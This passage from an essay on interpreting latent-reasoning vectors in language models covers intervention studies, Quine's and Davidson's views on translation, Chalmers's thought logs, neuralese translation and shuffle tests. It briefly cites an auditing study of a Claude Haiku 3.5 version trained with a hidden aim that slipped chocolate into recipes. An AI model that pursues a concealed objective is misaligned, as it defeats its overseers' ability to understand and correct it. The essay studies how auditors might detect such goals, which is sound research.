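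For pairs with a different intermediate value, such as 16 instead of 18, Ouali and colleagues also decoded the inserted vectors. PCCoT, in the table below, is a design that refines its vectors together instead of one after another:

| Model | Decoder shows the new value | Answer follows the vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
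| FLaRe | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

The decoder often found the new value in Coconut's vectors, but the answer seldom followed it. CODI's answer followed the vectors more often, but in about 60% of those cases the decoder hadn't shown the new value. The information that changed CODI's answer was evidently in a form that a list of likely tokens didn't reveal. In FLaRe, when the answer followed the vectors, the decoded equations nearly always showed the new value.

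Even the FLaRe result doesn't show that the model used the intermediate value, because the researchers moved all the vectors at once. The vectors for the second question may contain 19 as well as 16, so a model could copy the 19 without using the 16. A stricter test would change 18 to 16 and nothing else. If the model then answered 19, it must have done the addition with the new value. The spider-and-ant swap tested an unwritten step this way, but this is difficult with FLaRe because its eight vectors don't correspond to separate steps.

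### Accuracy can rise while the reasoning gets worse

All these tests used finished models. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) repeated one of them throughout training, using one of the same sets of logic puzzles. They edited 405 puzzles, each with two possible answers, so that the wrong answer became correct, and used a program to confirm each new answer. They then counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new answer.

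As Coconut training moved from two latent steps to three, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that switched when an edit made them wrong fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, as the model increasingly repeated its old answer. Late in training, it was right on 96.8% of edits that left the answer unchanged but only 20.9% of edits that changed it, so confusion about edited puzzles alone doesn't explain the errors. CODI hardly ever switched its answer at any stage.

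Replacing the vectors with random noise also had less and less effect on Coconut's answers, which suggests the model had found a shortcut from the question to the answer. According to Jin and colleagues, the loss happens when the reasoning becomes fully latent. When they delayed that point, the loss came later too. Training the vectors directly on the steps they had replaced made the model respond better to edits in the later stages.

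FLaRe shows a milder version of the same trade-off. A second round of training, which rewarded right answers on new questions, raised FLaRe's accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1%. But on the pairs it could solve unaided, the share of answers that followed the inserted vectors fell from 91% to 76%.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because some use stricter criteria for counting a step as found. Ouali and colleagues tested the same Coconut model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, that Dilgren and Wiegreffe had trained. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a full solution for at least 65% of the model's correct answers, while Ouali and colleagues found the expected results in order for only 19% of all problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most likely tokens at each step, accepted any of several valid solutions, and left out problems that the model got wrong. Ouali and colleagues used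 only the top token and accepted one solution.

How much a model relies on its vectors also depends heavily on the task. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems in two formats. As training went on, replacing the vectors with noise mattered less when the model had to choose between two answers, but more when it had to produce the number itself. Since the problems were identical, the answer format alone can determine whether a model comes to rely on its vectors. This may be why the vectors seem useless in studies of logic puzzles, which offer two answers, and useful in studies of open arithmetic. Li, Bai and colleagues zeroed single steps and found that stronger models also tend to depend less on any one vector.

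Researchers also draw different conclusions from interventions. Chang and colleagues changed up to 24% of a model's answers with small edits to an early vector, and regard this as evidence that the vectors guide the reasoning. But they chose the most effective edit by calculating which direction would make the correct answer more likely. This shows that the vector can affect the answer, but it doesn't test any reading of what the vector contains. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing written steps in the same way changed 95%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that replacing the vectors often shifted the model towards the other problem's answer, even though the model's final answer rarely changed.

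All the latent models in these studies learned from written solutions, which may be why ordinary words and numbers appear in their vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same decoders may fail on models that learn latent reasoning differently. Looped models can learn from ordinary text without worked solutions, and Ouali and colleagues list them as having no way to decode their steps. In 2025 Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Geiping's looped model as it did arithmetic. They found only limited evidence of a readable chain of steps, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoder.

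Outside arithmetic, researchers may not know which steps to expect. Nobody can list the steps a model should take to answer the potassium question, for example, so researchers can't search for a known solution. An auditor could still use a paired question, changing "patient" to "dog", inserting the vectors from that version into the original, and checking whether the model gives a dose for a dog.

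## What if no human word fits the content?

Most of the checks so far assume that whatever a model represents has a name in some human language. That assumption was safe for Linear B, since Greek had words for the tripods, horses and wheels on the tablets. But if a model sorts its inputs into categories people have never needed to name, a verbalizer will describe them with the nearest English phrases. Those phrases may fit often enough to pass many tests without being correct.

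Chess programs offer some evidence that a model can represent content that no human word fits. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper layers, where they describe the representations as alien. However, accuracy would also fall if the deeper layers held the same ideas in a form that was harder to detect, or if the network no longer used those ideas there.

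### Rabbits and rabbit stages

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even a translation between two human languages can fit all the evidence without being the only correct one. He imagined a linguist learning a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker says "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist also has to work out which of these means yes, for example by repeating the speaker's own statements and seeing which answer the speaker gives.

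Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?". In Quine's terms, the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning. But whenever a rabbit is present, a brief stage of its life and its attached parts are present too. "Gavagai" could refer to any of these, and the speaker's answers would be the same.

The linguist might ask whether this is the same gavagai as the one a minute ago, since a rabbit lasts for more than a minute and a brief stage doesn't. But the linguist also has to translate "the same". As the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains, another translation could turn the question into "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and the answer would again be yes. Quine concluded that translation manuals could contradict each other and still all fit everything the speakers would ever say. He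 accepted that a practical linguist would choose "rabbit" but insisted, according to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), that the choice has no objective basis.

Quine's alternative translations are supposed to agree about every possible message, so a longer message can't eliminate them as it does the false solutions to a cipher. Critics have looked for sentences on which the translations disagree. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1975 that a brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part but isn't a white rabbit. If speakers refuse to call it a "white gavagai", then "gavagai" probably doesn't refer to rabbit parts. A defender of Quine can reply that the speakers' word for "white" means "belonging to a white animal". *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) describes a series of such counterexamples and of attempts to repair the argument. Each repair makes the translation more complicated, but Quine would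 deny that the simpler translation is therefore the true one.

### The principle of charity

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, took up the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter needs to know what speakers believe to work out what their sentences mean, and needs to know what the sentences mean to work out what the speakers believe. Davidson's solution was to start by assuming that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about the world around them, and to work out meanings from there. He called this assumption the principle of charity, and thought that nobody could interpret anyone without it.

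The principle of charity rules out many translations. If "gavagai" meant "thunderstorm", the speakers would be wrong nearly every time they used it. But the principle gives no reason to choose "rabbit" over "rabbit stage", because the speakers would be right on exactly the same occasions under either translation.

Assuming that the speaker is like us is also riskier for a model than for a person. Quine observed that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" takes for granted that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. That is reasonable when the speaker has the same kind of eyes and body as we do and may also hunt rabbits. A language model learned from text by predicting tokens, so other distinctions may be more useful to it. Auditors are also often looking for beliefs that a charitable interpreter would explain away. For example, when the version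 of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim put chocolate in recipes, a charitable interpreter would have assumed it was trying to make the food taste better.

### What interventions can settle

Suppose the activation from the potassium question represents the user as someone who is about to give the drug in person. This category includes many doctors, nurses and vets, but not a retired doctor who is merely curious. English has no single word for it, though a phrase can describe it, as with any example that can be written down. A verbalizer would probably write "the user is a doctor".

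An intervention can show that the "doctor" reading is wrong, even though it predicted earlier answers quite well, because the two readings predict different behaviour. If the direction represents doctors, adding it should make the model more likely to assume that the user went to medical school. If it represents people about to give the drug, adding it should make the answer more practical, with the dose and the speed of injection first, without changing what the model assumes about the user's education.

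Researchers can't use an intervention to distinguish between readings that predict the same behaviour in every case, such as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". This rarely matters in an audit, since an auditor who only wants to know what the model will do can use either reading. A more serious limitation is that researchers can only test the readings they think of. If nobody proposes "about to give the drug", the experiments may show that "doctor" is an imperfect reading without revealing a better one.

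### Chalmers's thought log

Quine deliberately ignored what happens inside a speaker's head because he was interested in the public use of language. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, instead uses what happens inside the system. He builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis didn't regard this as a practical task, since nobody knows that much about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers have nearly complete knowledge of the computations in an AI system.

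He proposes that they try to build a thought log, a running list of a system's propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "it will rain", with an attitude towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a 25% chance. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, then the goal of making that move.

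A list of active concepts doesn't show how the system combines them. As Chalmers notes, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition isn't enough without the system's attitude toward it, because a system that predicts a war is very different from one that wants a war.

Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind, to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. These attitudes may not match familiar ones such as belief and desire, and researchers may have to invent better categories. Lewis wanted to record each attitude with a sentence in our language or Karl's. Chalmers thinks some propositions may not be expressible in either, and that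 recording them, even imperfectly, may require new notation.

Chalmers uses two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what a state represents. One is based on what the state carries information about, which a probe measures. The other is based on how the system uses the state, which researchers test by intervening. Chalmers reports a common view that neither is sufficient alone. The information principle works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open, as Quine would expect.

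On a popular theory of meaning, even both together would not be enough, because content also depends on a system's surroundings. If another planet had a different substance that looked and behaved just like water, a person there with a brain identical to yours would be thinking about that substance, not water. Two identical models in different surroundings could likewise represent different things, and changing their activations would not reveal the difference. Chalmers suggests that for most purposes a log could use a description that fits both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here".

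No existing method comes close to producing a full thought log. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and an ordinary probe tests only one proposition. Chalmers sees some promise in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues. To recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", they probe for names and countries separately, then detect which ones the model has linked.

### Messages that lead to the same beliefs

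A translation can also be judged by what it leads a listener to believe, even if the two languages have no matching words. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) applied this idea to "neuralese", the code of vectors that neural networks had learned to send each other while playing cooperative games. People now also use the word for latent reasoning, as in the forum post *reflections on neuralese*, where a model's vectors go back into the model itself instead of to a partner.

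In one game, two cars must cross a junction without seeing each other. The networks driving them exchange vectors, which might give their exact positions or only announce when they enter and leave the junction. No one speaks both the networks' language and a human one, so Andreas and colleagues recorded networks playing with networks and people playing with people. They then asked what a listener could infer from each message about the speaker's situation.

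Let x_a be what the speaker can see and x_b what the listener can see. After receiving a message z, a rational listener should hold the belief:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

This gives a probability for each situation the speaker might be in. The mismatch between a vector z and an English phrase z′ is the average distance between the beliefs they produce, over the situations where they are likely to be used:

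q(z, z′) = average of KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))

The best translation is the phrase with the smallest q. If q is zero, the two messages always lead to the same belief.

Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with two small languages. One has a name for each of three shapes, while the other describes their number of sides only as "many" or "few". "Many" covers the hexagon and one other shape, and "few" covers the third. A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain of the shape, while one who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half. The mismatch between their beliefs is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. A listener who hears "few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, which makes the mismatch infinite, so "many" is the best translation of "hexagon".

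Suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The hexagon is large, but the other shape with many sides is small, so "many" leaves the listener guessing. "Few" would always produce the right action, because the shape with few sides is also large. A translator designed only to maximize reward would therefore say "few", which is false of the hexagon. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them. They also proved that if the mismatch is at most D, measured with natural logarithms, the listener's average reward falls by at most √(2D) on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. In the hexagon example, D is about 0.69, so the limit is above 1 and provides no guarantee.

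This method is useful when no word fits, because q measures how bad the best available phrase is. A verbalizer gives no such warning.

The researchers collected over 2,000 messages from nearly 400 driving games between people. They tested translations by giving a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and asking which one the speaker had been in. They compared the results with those from random phrases and from a direct method, which chose the phrase people would most probably use in the situations where the network sent the vector being translated. In place of a human listener, they used a simple model that agreed with people's choices 77% of the time.

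| Speaker and listener | Random phrase | Direct method | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network to simulated human | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| Human to network | 50% | 45% | 61% |

Belief matching did best in both directions, but was only moderately better than guessing. Without translation, networks understood each other 85% of the time, and the simulated human understood people 77% of the time. The method did better in simpler games, where the speaker had to pick out a colour or a picture of a bird. With colours, the simulated human did slightly better on the network's translated messages than on people's messages.

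This method would be much harder to apply to a chat model. In a game, researchers can list the situations a speaker might be in and estimate how often each message occurs in them. Nobody has a list of everything an activation might represent about a user. The translations also came from a fixed set of phrases, so a better description might have been missing.

### Teaching a concept without naming it

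If people can learn a concept from examples, nobody has to put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any person, so it may use ideas that people have never had.

The researchers looked for these ideas by comparing the moves AlphaZero preferred with weaker alternatives. If z⁺ is an activation from the better line of play and z⁻ one from the worse line, they wanted a direction v for which:

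v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

They searched for directions that satisfied this throughout the line of play while using as few of the activation's numbers as possible. Many such directions would be useless to a human player, so they kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from example positions and it contained information missing from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

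| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages. If a third of them came in each stage, the group got 13 out of 52 right before studying and 24 out of 52 afterwards, and the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. A difference this large would arise by luck less than one time in twenty if the puzzles were independent and equally difficult, but puzzles on the same concept aren't independent. The study also had no control group, and the grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as AlphaZero's tendency to play unusual moves. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and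 Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the study as preliminary and small.

Even a large and well-controlled improvement would not fully solve Quine's problem. A grandmaster who chooses the same moves as AlphaZero on a dozen new puzzles may have learned a different concept that happens to lead to those moves. Harder puzzles could expose the difference, and they are easy to produce in chess. It is less clear how an auditor would grade the answers if the concept were about a model's view of its user.

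### Does the translation make more sense in order?

People who want to translate whale calls have no bilingual text and no list of what whales talk about. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* that translation may still be possible if the calls are complex enough. But a language model can produce a fluent translation of anything, so researchers need a way to tell when a translation is invented.

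Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a shuffle test. The translator translates each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order and in a random order, and says which makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original order, so guessing gives 0.5.

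In one imaginary conversation, a young whale asks to dive. Its mother replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale objects that it was fifty. The objection makes sense only after the mother's reply. If a translator had invented each turn separately, the turns would be unconnected, and shuffling them would make little difference. The test therefore catches invented translations that would look convincing one at a time.

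To test whether the score tracks accuracy, Paradise and colleagues used human languages with little text online. They took 100 Wikipedia articles in ten such languages, had 15 OpenAI models translate each article's first six paragraphs separately, and used GPT-5 as the judge. Six paragraphs have 719 possible wrong orders, so they sampled ten and asked GPT-5 about each one twice, swapping which version came first. They compared the results with a conventional score, for which another model checked each translation against the English article on the same subject.

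Across single translations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.54. Averaging the scores for each translator raised it to 0.96, and with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented, it was 0.78. Averaging removes a lot of noise, some of which came from English articles that weren't exact translations. But the translators ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and newer models do better at almost everything, so many other measures of ability would also have put them in roughly the right order. The 0.54 figure is a better guide to how far to trust the test on a single translation.

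A perfect translator can also score badly on the test. If cows only repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", their conversation makes as much sense in any order, and the score will be about 0.5. Paradise and colleagues also describe how a bad translator could score perfectly. If messages begin with increasing numbers, it could get the numbers right and invent everything else. Someone who read the translations would soon notice this. A consistent mistake, such as translating every mention of diving as flying, is harder to spot because the conversation would still make sense in its original order.

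Researchers could apply the shuffle test to a verbalizer's descriptions of successive activations, but they would first have to remove any words quoted from the text. Otherwise a judge could order the descriptions from those words alone, as with the numbered messages.

### One activation, three criteria

We can try all three criteria on the activation that represents someone about to give the drug in person. Suppose 60% of the users who produce it are doctors, 25% are nurses and 15% are vets. Someone who reads "doctor" might expect 96% doctors, 3% nurses and 1% vets, a mismatch of 0.94 bits. Someone who reads "health worker" might expect 45% doctors, 50% nurses and 5% vets, a mismatch of 0.24 bits. "Health worker" is therefore the better label under belief matching, but the method can produce it only if it is on the list of candidates.

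For a teaching test, researchers could show people messages that do and don't produce the activation, then ask them to sort new messages. A second group would sort the same new messages using only the label. If the people who studied examples sorted more accurately, the label must be missing something. For a shuffle test, researchers could shuffle the verbalizer's descriptions from several points in a conversation and ask a judge what order they came in.

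| Proposed reading | Belief matching | Teaching | Shuffle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | fails, because "health worker" is closer | fails if examples teach more | passes |
| "A health worker" | passes as the nearest phrase | may fail by a smaller margin | passes |
| Examples without a name | gives no score | passes if people learn to sort new messages | gives no score |
| "A student revising for an exam", every time | fails | fails | passes |
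| A different invented job each time | fails | fails | fails |

The imaginary student passes the shuffle test because a conversation about revision can be as orderly as one about treatment. This test takes the least effort of the three and catches only the crudest inventions. Belief matching and teaching can both detect a label that only nearly fits, but a category that the model represents and never uses could pass them too, so researchers would still have to intervene to check that the model uses it. If even the best phrase on a long list had a large mismatch, but people easily learned the category from examples, that would be good evidence that the model represents something English has no short name for.
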